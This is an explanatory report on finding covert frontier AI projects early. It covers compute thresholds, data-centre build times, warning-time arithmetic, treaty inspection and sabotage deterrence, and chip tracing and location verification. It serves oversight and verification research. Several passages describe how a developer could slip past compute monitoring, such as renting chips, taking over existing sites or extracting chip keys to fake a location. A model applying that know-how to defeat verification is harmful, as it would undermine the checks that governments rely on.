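# Detecting new computing power early as a defence against covert frontier AI development

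## What is covert frontier AI development, and what must it acquire first?

Covert frontier AI development means building a frontier AI model while hiding it from people who have a right to know about it or are trying to find out. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability at a given time. The developer might be a government that fears its rivals, a company avoiding its regulator, a country breaking an agreement, or a private group with enough money.

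Covert developers of frontier AI need algorithms, data and compute, meaning the computing power that trains and runs AI models and the chips that supply it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls compute the easiest of the three to monitor because it is physical. It sits in buildings and draws electricity, whereas anyone can copy algorithms and data onto a drive. A developer must also have compute before the model exists, so many researchers would look for it first.

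### Training runs and chips

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers. A training run is the process that sets them. To train a language model, software has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, changes the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this across an enormous body of data. This long first phase is called pre-training. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts both phases as training runs because both change the weights.

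A run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A chip's speed is the number of operations it can do each second, or FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares total compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

AI chips are processors designed for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Because they differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One Nvidia H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision, and a chip twice as fast counts as two.

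Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, lists the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cluster at roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. That many chips would finish the run in 59 days at peak speed, but real clusters never sustain their peak, and at half of it the run would take about four months. Developers do not always publish their training compute, so larger runs may well have happened. The compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate runs in late 2026 will probably exceed 10^27 FLOP.

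The largest data centre has also grown, from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to about 760,000 by May 2026, and Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, xAI's site in Tennessee, to pass a million that summer. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the largest sites in November by the electrical power available to their computers: about 1,037 megawatts (MW) at New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, 946 MW at Colossus 2 and 824 MW at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch expects about four in five of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

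### The stages of a project

A project first needs money. It then needs computing power, which it can get either by obtaining chips, securing a site with electricity and installing the chips there, or by renting from a cloud provider. Both routes count as compute provisioning. After that, the project can move on to training, testing and use.

Covert frontier AI development would take a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which draws about 130 MW according to Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), would therefore cost close to $6 billion. Training figures usually leave out the experiments that come before the final run. Epoch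 AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development was about $9 billion in 2025. The time needed to raise such sums depends on the backer, since a government may need only one budget while a company may need several rounds of investment.

The developer next needs chips, which few firms can supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones. The developer may have to wait months to buy chips, but can rent them as soon as a cloud provider has free capacity.

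Published figures for how long it takes to build and power a data centre vary widely. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, gives 18 to 24 months for the shell of a data centre in most US markets, and an average wait of four years for electricity. Frontier sites have been faster. Epoch found that those it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a full gigawatt, and xAI reportedly built its first Colossus site in 122 days. This is partly because AI companies do not always wait for a grid connection. The Abilene site, for example, was planned to start on its own gas turbines. A secret project might be faster still if a government waived the permits, or slower if every contractor needed vetting. Vetting could be a large task, as Abilene had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025.

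Installation means fitting out the building, mounting the racks of chips and connecting the network. Epoch AI allows 150 days for it, starting when the roof is complete. On a large campus, installation overlaps with construction, since the first buildings can be running while builders are still working on the last.

Training takes months. Epoch AI estimates that a run longer than about 9 months (with a range of about 6 to 14) is not worth it, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a developer who started later would do better.

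Testing has no fixed length, and a developer with no regulator or customers to satisfy could cut it short. Inference, which means running the model for users, can begin immediately on the same chips. A popular public product may eventually use far more compute for inference than for training, but a secret model with a few hundred users would not.

A project that starts from scratch will usually spend a year or more on provisioning and less than a year on training. One that already has the chips skips most of the provisioning.

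### Who might do it

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) names three kinds of likely treaty violators: secret state projects, established AI companies, and academics or other researchers with few resources. But developers can also work in secret where there is no treaty, so it is also useful to ask whom they are hiding from.

A state that hides AI development from its rivals may not be breaking any rule. It already has land, guarded sites, money and the legal power to keep people quiet. Supplying 130 MW of electricity would be a small obstacle. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Chips would be harder for most countries to get, because they would have to import them. China is at least a partial exception. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in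 Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, mostly or entirely Huawei's own chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but not far short of the cluster used to train Grok 4. If the Chinese government took over the site for a secret training run, it would not need to buy or build anything.

The same problem is worse with a company hiding from its regulator. It already has the staff and data, and it owns the chips or rents them on long-term contracts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Such a company's data centres are no secret, but it would hide the purpose or size of a particular run. A regulator who watched only for new purchases would probably miss it.

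A party breaking an agreement is usually a state. Unlike a state with no agreement to break, it has declared facilities, whose existence and owner the monitoring body knows, and these are open to inspection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the danger into three: monitored chips that the party misuses, new chips that never enter the monitoring system, and old chips that it never declared. Only the new chips involve an acquisition that someone could catch after the agreement starts. A government that expected a treaty could set the old chips aside before signing.

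A private group outside the AI industry starts with the fewest resources. It may have money or a few able researchers, but it would have to obtain nearly everything else, most easily by renting. Scher expects any progress it makes to be slow or to come through some new approach to AI. The group could still do useful research, since about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Training a frontier model would take far more computing power and make the group a large customer of some supplier.

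### Compute thresholds

A project can be called covert only if there is a rule about what it should have disclosed. In AI the rule is often a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which obligations apply to a training run or a group of chips. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls a threshold "a simple decision rule", under which those above the number get more scrutiny than those below it.

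The main compute threshold in force is in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Grok 4 took about fifty times that much compute to train. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It set a separate threshold for computing clusters, at 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, when only the very largest sites had reached the cluster threshold. California's legislature also passed a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

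These laws ask for disclosure and precautions, and they depend heavily on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the US set up an independent technical way to check the reported figures. There is also no agreed way to count compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so whether a model exceeds a threshold can depend on the method used. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that compute spent on inference does not count towards either threshold.

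Treaty proposals go further and would ban training runs above a certain size. Scher and colleagues would monitor runs from 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24, which would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, suggests an initial ceiling of 10^25. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, would require a licence from 10^25 and ban runs above 10^27.

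Some proposals also limit hardware, since a training run is easier to prevent if nobody has the chips for it. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The table roughly estimates what a developer would need to reach each level in six months. It assumes H100s running at half their peak speed, each costing about $31,000 and using about 1.3 kilowatts. The cost includes only the chips.

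| Training run | Rule at this level | H100s needed | Cost of chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 130 | $4 million | 0.2 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act; ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1,300 | $40 million | 1.7 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | US reporting line, revoked | 13,000 | $400 million | 17 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | Bans proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre | 130,000 | $4 billion | 170 MW |

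The choice of threshold therefore determines what an inspector has to look for. A secret run just above 10^27 FLOP needs a site that draws about as much power as Huawei's in Inner Mongolia. A run just above 10^24 FLOP needs little more than the 100 H100-equivalents in Koopmanschap and Barten's example, which fit in a 12-metre container. Lower thresholds also cover many more lawful projects. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Raising the threshold would keep the number of covered projects small, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires.

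## Why would finding the computing power early matter more than finding the model later?

The main reason to look for compute first is that hardware is much harder to hide than software. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute a good point of control. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, meaning that a seller or a government can physically keep chips from someone, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or trained models. It is quantifiable, so people can measure it, report it and check the report. Its supply is concentrated, because a few firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

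Sastry and colleagues were writing about AI policy in general. For a secret project, their reasoning leads to an argument with four premises:

1. A frontier model needs a great deal of compute.
2. Acquiring that compute is slow and leaves physical traces.
3. Others can respond before the training ends.
4. Once the weights exist, the developer can copy them, so a later response achieves less.

If all four are true, someone who finds the data centre during construction can still stop the model from being developed, while someone who finds the finished model can only try to limit its use.

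### Compute and its traces

The need for compute is clearest for the largest general-purpose models. Sastry and colleagues note that some specialised systems achieve impressive results with much less compute, and they list small models with dangerous abilities as one limit of their approach.

Among general models, the usual counterexample is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in an online magazine, notes that R1 cost considerably less than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure. Senior officials from two US administrations said it had surprised them. But R1's training, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would still require about 500 H100s running for six months, and those chips would cost about $16 million. The case shows that observers can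 overestimate how much compute a rival needs.

Larger computing sites are easier to detect. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty relies on finding hidden chips, think that a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These figures are their judgements and are not based on tests.

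The other half of the second premise, that acquiring computing power is slow, is true mainly for a developer who starts from nothing. It is much less true for one who rents chips or already owns them.

### What changes once the weights exist

A trained model's weights are a computer file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training the model may have taken tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy takes very few. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the model. That is also the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

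Scher and colleagues want to stop a dangerous model before anyone has finished training it because, they argue, governments would afterwards have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. They do not think it feasible to stop people from running models whose weights are already public, so their treaty would ban only large amounts of further training on them. They also warn that a model able to do much of the work of AI research could make up for limits on hardware by finding more efficient algorithms.

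Acting late would still limit some uses of the model. A secret developer has good reason not to hand out copies, and one copy on 16 chips can do only a limited amount of work. A government that wanted thousands of AI agents working around the clock would need a large data centre to run them, and would lose them if it lost the site. A developer who wanted the model for one narrow task might need only the 16 chips. Outsiders will often not know which use the developer intends.

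### Warning time

Warning time is the time between observers detecting a project and the developer finishing its model. Earlier detection lengthens it, but the developer can shorten it by using more chips, because the same training then takes fewer days.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, works out how many chips a run of 10^27 FLOP would need if it took 740 days, or about two years:

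10^27 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 740 × 86,400) ≈ 19,800 H100s

The first number in the brackets is the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice its speed at 16 bits. The 0.4 assumes the chips average 40% of that peak, and the last two numbers convert 740 days to seconds. The calculation also assumes the chips never stop, which favours the developer. The earlier estimate of 130,000 H100s for a run of this size assumed 16-bit arithmetic and only six months of training. Parshall puts the site's power draw at 32 MW including cooling, and satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 MW.

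With five times as many chips, about 99,000, the run would take 148 days, but the site would draw about 160 MW. A developer can therefore finish sooner only by building a bigger, more conspicuous site.

Suppose that builders break ground on 1 January 2027 and finish the roof a year later. The developer takes the 150 days that Epoch AI allows for installation and starts training on 1 June 2028. The model is ready in June 2030 if the developer uses 19,800 chips, or in late October 2028 if it uses 99,000.

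| Illustrative date of detection | Stage of the project | Warning time with 19,800 chips | Warning time with 99,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | Three months into construction | 38 months | 19 months |
| 1 January 2028 | Roof complete | 29 months | 10 months |
| 1 June 2028 | Training begins | 24 months | 5 months |
| Depends on the run | Halfway through training | 12 months | 2.5 months |

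An observer who notices the project when training begins, rather than in April 2027, loses 14 months of warning in both cases. That is a little over a third of the total warning time for the smaller cluster, but almost three quarters for the larger one. If analysts then took two months to be sure of what they were looking at, they would have about three months left to act against the larger project.

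The example favours the observer in two ways. First, it assumes there is construction to see. If a government took over an existing data centre with 99,000 H100-equivalents, only the bottom two rows would apply, and the warning time would be five months at most. Second, it counts early warnings that would be vague. In April 2027 the evidence would be foundations and perhaps an order for electrical equipment, which could belong to any data centre. By June 2028 there might be better evidence of the site's purpose, but there would be much less time to act on it.

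### The longest run worth starting

A developer could make a site smaller still by training for even longer. Parshall sets the limit at about two years using a formula that Epoch AI published in 2022:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

T is the length, in years, of the longest training run worth starting. The other terms are yearly growth rates: g_H for the computing performance that a dollar buys, g_S for the efficiency of algorithms, and g_I for spending. The rates are logarithmic, so something that grows threefold a year has a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1.

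The formula assumes that a run keeps the chips and methods it began with. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Each extra year of training means starting a year earlier, with worse chips, worse algorithms and a smaller budget. If g is the sum of the growth rates of chip performance, algorithmic efficiency and budget, the useful compute in a run of length T is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. In a longer run, the developer would lose more by starting early than they gained from the extra time.

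Parshall puts current annual growth at 1.37-fold for hardware, threefold for algorithms and 3.5-fold for spending, which gives a limit of about 4.5 months. Epoch AI's own estimate of nine months would correspond to growth about half as fast. For a world under a treaty like Scher and colleagues', Parshall uses much lower annual rates from a paper by Robi Rahman: 6% for hardware, 50% for algorithms and 3% for spending. The limit then rises to about two years.

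Most of the remaining growth in that scenario comes from algorithms, so the two-year limit depends on how well a ban on research works. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year despite the ban, the limit would be about ten months, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 48,000 chips.

The formula also suggests that under a treaty, inspectors would have more time to find a covert project but would be looking for a smaller site. Today a small, slow project has little appeal, because the compute used in frontier runs grows about fivefold a year. By the time a two-year run of 10^27 FLOP finished, others would be using about 25 times as much. If a treaty held everyone else back, the same slow run could put its developer ahead.

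### Timely warning in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have long worked with a similar idea, called timely warning. They try to detect missing nuclear material early enough for governments to act before someone turns it into a bomb.

The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, sets a target detection time for each kind of material, which determines how often its inspectors visit. The target is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months for the same material in used reactor fuel, and a year for material that needs more processing, such as low-enriched uranium. The IAEA may accept longer times in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

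NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a think-tank study, explains the reasoning behind these figures. Detection should take roughly no longer than it takes to convert the material into bomb components. The estimate of conversion time assumes that the country already has the necessary facilities, has tested its processes, and has built the non-nuclear parts of the weapon.

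The equivalent assumption for AI would be that the developer has its code, data and staff ready and only has to do the training run. A run of 10^27 FLOP on 99,000 installed H100s would then take 148 days, so an inspector who came every three months would arrive before it finished. But Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the same chips could finish one of that size in about three and a half hours, too quickly for any schedule of visits to catch. Their treaty would instead give inspectors continuing access to the chips at first, and require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

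The comparison with nuclear material is imperfect in three ways. A kilogram of plutonium can only be in one bomb, whereas a developer can copy a model any number of times. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the compute needed for a given AI capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Weapons-grade material has few innocent uses, so finding a hidden stock of it is strong evidence of a weapons programme. Finding a hall full of AI chips is weaker evidence of covert AI development, because the chips might be running an ordinary commercial service such as a shopping assistant.

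Nuclear inspectors also know what they are trying to prevent, but Scher and colleagues admit that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI model will be able to do before its developer trains it. Nobody therefore knows which training run will produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues use compute as a substitute for capability because they can measure compute.

### Responses under a treaty

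Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a detailed plan for what to do after a detection. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would decide by consensus. A technical body under it would track chips, monitor facilities and collect reports.

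Under the treaty, each country would have 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a monitored facility. It would also have to update its register at least every 90 days. Once the 120 days had passed, an undeclared cluster above that size would itself be a violation. The treaty would also presume that anyone who broke its limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not need to prove the developer's intent.

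A country with a suspicion would first put a question to the other side, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to answer. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the council could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. On paper, the question and inspection would take about a week, plus however long the council needs to decide, so even a project with five months of training left would not finish before inspectors arrived.

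The council is the weak point, because it needs consensus to approve an inspection. If the suspected site were in China or the United States, that country could veto the inspection. Challenge inspections are also limited to 20 a year in any one country, so the accuser would need good evidence about where to look. The draft partly makes up for this by having both powers run their own intelligence efforts, with access to everything the technical body knows.

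If the council did find a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Cutting off chips works only while the developer is still waiting for them. The treaty would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval for each transfer, so the body could stop a half-built project by refusing a delivery. Refusing a delivery would not stop a run already under way on installed chips. Sanctions are slower and less certain to work. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which continued its nuclear programme in spite of them.

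As a last resort, the draft would allow "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A country with credible evidence could act without the council's prior approval, though the council would review the action afterwards. The country would have to try sanctions and appeals to the UN first, except in an emergency. Finding a project a few weeks before completion would probably count as an emergency. Perhaps the best reason to detect projects early is that a government with 19 months to act can wait for an inspection or stop a shipment, while one with a few weeks may have to choose between force and doing nothing.

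Scher and colleagues discuss a serious objection to their plan. The plan lets countries keep their existing chips, so a country that decided to break the treaty openly might succeed quickly. If every country dismantled its chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give others far more time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because it preserves the use of existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

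They also say that there is not yet the political will for such a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft describes a gradual route to it. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking AI hardware at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. The channels alone could prevent some false alarms, since each side could ask about a new site before drawing conclusions.

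### The threat of sabotage

Countries can also act without a treaty, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect them to. *Superintelligence Strategy*, their policy paper, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. The threat would also give states leverage to demand inspections.

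For this to work, rivals must notice the project in time. Hendrycks has suggested that they act when thousands of AIs begin doing fully automated AI research, a process he expects to take months and be noticeable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues in reply that this point is about as late as anyone could react. The research could also move too fast for an outsider to respond, and because AI takes over research gradually, there may be no clear moment when a state crosses that threshold.

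MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop a project. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, sabotage between the United States and China slowed AI development but never halted it, though the author admits the sample is limited. If sabotage only causes delay, a rival has to begin sabotage earlier to gain the same protection, or move on to broader and more dangerous attacks.

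MIRI would instead draw the line earlier, at chip fabrication or the concentration of compute in data centres, where outsiders can see it. AI Frontiers' commentary makes clear that chips and data centres are imperfect evidence of progress towards superintelligence. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence and attack. It might also miss a real project that relied on a new algorithm. Moving the line earlier makes crossings easier to see but also means that more harmless projects cross it, so an early sign is a better reason to ask questions than to attack.

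Developers may also learn to protect themselves. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends MAIM, answers that the pursuit of superintelligence creates these tensions with or without MAIM, and that the right measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into more stable deterrence. States may be tempted to sabotage rivals even without MAIM, but they would still need a way to tell a dangerous data centre from an ordinary one.

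Some researchers would rather make early warning less critical. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) suggests combining resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A country that expected to withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to strike on weak evidence. Such resilience would not help much if the danger were a model that its own developer could not control, which is what worries MIRI most.

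### Monitoring without the other side's consent

A government can start monitoring computing power without waiting for a treaty. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. A month earlier, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP was uncertain about the size of the risk but thought it serious enough to justify 23 preparatory measures, including the monitoring.

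IFP gives two reasons for finding the computing power early. Technical checks at declared data centres can reassure a country only if it is confident that the other side has no large undeclared ones. The checks also might not be ready when governments or companies want an agreement, since by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people in the world work on the technology. Intelligence agencies would then probably have to do much of the checking.

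IFP suggests detecting new computing power through intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared imagery, and accounting for chips in the supply chain. It compares this to how US agencies track fissile material in support of the IAEA, whose inspectors have used governments' intelligence to investigate undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea.

Unilateral monitoring has the advantage that a rival cannot veto it. But IFP wants the agencies to learn both where foreign competitors' compute is and how they are using it, and the second task is harder. A satellite can show that a large data centre exists, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one. The recommendation is also about foreign competitors, so it would do little to help a regulator find a training run hidden by domestic companies.

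## Can AI chips be traced from the factory to their owner?

Researchers can trace most AI chips to the company that owns them, largely because few firms make the chips. But the rest are enough to fill many secret data centres, and a sales record shows only a chip's first buyer.

### From the lithography machine to the buyer

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A chip factory, or fab, uses lithography machines to print circuits on the wafer with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. TSMC uses them to make advanced logic chips, which do the calculations.

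The processor needs fast memory close to it. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips. The three firms that make it are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS that nobody else offers at a comparable scale.

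After packaging, many more firms handle the chips. Server makers build them into machines, often eight chips to a machine, and sell the machines to cloud companies directly or through distributors and resellers.

| Step | Main firms | Records the step normally creates |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Export licences, delivery and servicing records for each machine |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Orders from chip designers, wafers processed, chips that pass testing |
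| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks shipped to each customer |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips, test results, serial numbers |
| Server assembly | Several, including Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro | Which chips went into which server, and who ordered it |
| Distribution | Many distributors and resellers | Invoices, customs declarations, statements about the end user |
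| Purchase | Thousands of buyers | Company asset lists, warranty and support requests |

The early records are good for counting chips, and investigators can check one record against another. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, for example, so a fab that secretly made 100,000 extra H100s would need 500,000 extra stacks from one of three suppliers. Only the later records show who ends up with the chips, and they are spread across thousands of firms, some of which may have reason to falsify them.

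Koopmanschap and Barten think a monitoring body could prevent unmonitored actors from getting new chips if it tracked each chip from fabrication to installation, refused transfers to unmonitored sites by default and halted production at any fab it could not track. They argue that a fab for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. If tracking failed, governments could still stop all production at the few plants that make these chips.

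Their judgement covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, and it excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. They also compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that six would track chip production, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

### Accounting by subtraction

Anyone who knows how many chips exist can subtract those with a known owner:

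untraced chips = chips produced − chips traced

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI to estimate how many chips can be traced to an owner. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to an owning company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

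A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would hold about 0.5% of the total. The 4.5 million untraced chips would fill 45 such clusters, and the last million would fill ten. Subtracting the traced chips from the total therefore cannot rule out a hidden cluster of this size.

It would also struggle to reveal a new one. If the estimate of production is wrong by just 1%, the answer is wrong by about 200,000 chips. Suppose that the estimates of chips produced and chips traced have independent errors of the same percentage, r. For a shortfall of 100,000 chips to be twice the combined error, the calculation in millions of chips is:

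r × √(20.2² + 15.7²) = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.2%

Outsiders working from company accounts and sales estimates are unlikely to get that close. Some chips are also in warehouses or on lorries at any moment, about 170,000 for every million made in a year if two months pass between packaging and installation.

Better records would make chips much easier to trace. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between items they can count, such as fuel assemblies, and bulk material they have to measure, such as powders and solutions, where small measurement errors add up. Chips are countable items with serial numbers, so a government with access to the manufacturers' files could in principle account for every one. Without those files, an analyst can still notice a large change in the share of chips that are untraced. If that share rose from 22% to 30%, for instance, another 1.6 million chips would be untraced, which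 would be worth investigating.

Identifying a chip's owner doesn't necessarily reveal its location. Epoch has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the chips, or roughly three million, although it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. A known owner may also hide what it uses the chips for.

### Chip registries

A chip registry would replace these estimates with a list of each chip's serial number, owner and location. Owners would have to update their entries after selling, moving or scrapping a chip. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry. Manufacturers could enter new chips before shipping them, but the registry would depend on owners to report older chips.

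Somebody then has to check that the chips are at their registered locations. The simplest method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is to send inspectors to count the chips and install security cameras so that nobody can remove chips unseen. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments could start doing this immediately if they had access to the data centres.

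Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 10% of a site's registered chips were missing, a random sample of 50 serial numbers would include at least one of them 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9^50). If only 1% were missing, the same sample would include one about 40% of the time, and inspectors would have to check 300 chips to raise that to 95%. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a company that has sold much of its stock, but it is much less reliable for detecting small losses. Inspectors would also need a way to tell whether the chip in the rack is the registered one or a substitute.

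### Location verification by signal delay

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is, without anyone visiting. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the round trip. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

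Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most 100 km. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds must be within about 300 km of it. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to respond over fibre. A cautious verifier would assume that the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, but the response would still take at least 25 milliseconds.

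Slow equipment and busy networks can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. An honest owner may therefore fail the test because of a poor connection, but a smuggled chip should not be able to pass it from the wrong continent. The main weakness is the key. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. They think chips probably need better tamper protection before governments can rely on this method, and they suggest building the check into new chips or adding a second processor alongside existing ones.

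Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, or about a third of a millisecond at fibre speed. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. It might not distinguish Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, which matters when the owner rents it out.

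### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free service introduced in 2025, already does some of this. In May 2026, Nvidia was still promoting it mainly as a way for customers to see all their GPUs in one place, monitor their health and check their integrity. In early November 2026, cloud firms in Southeast Asia reportedly had to register with the service to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

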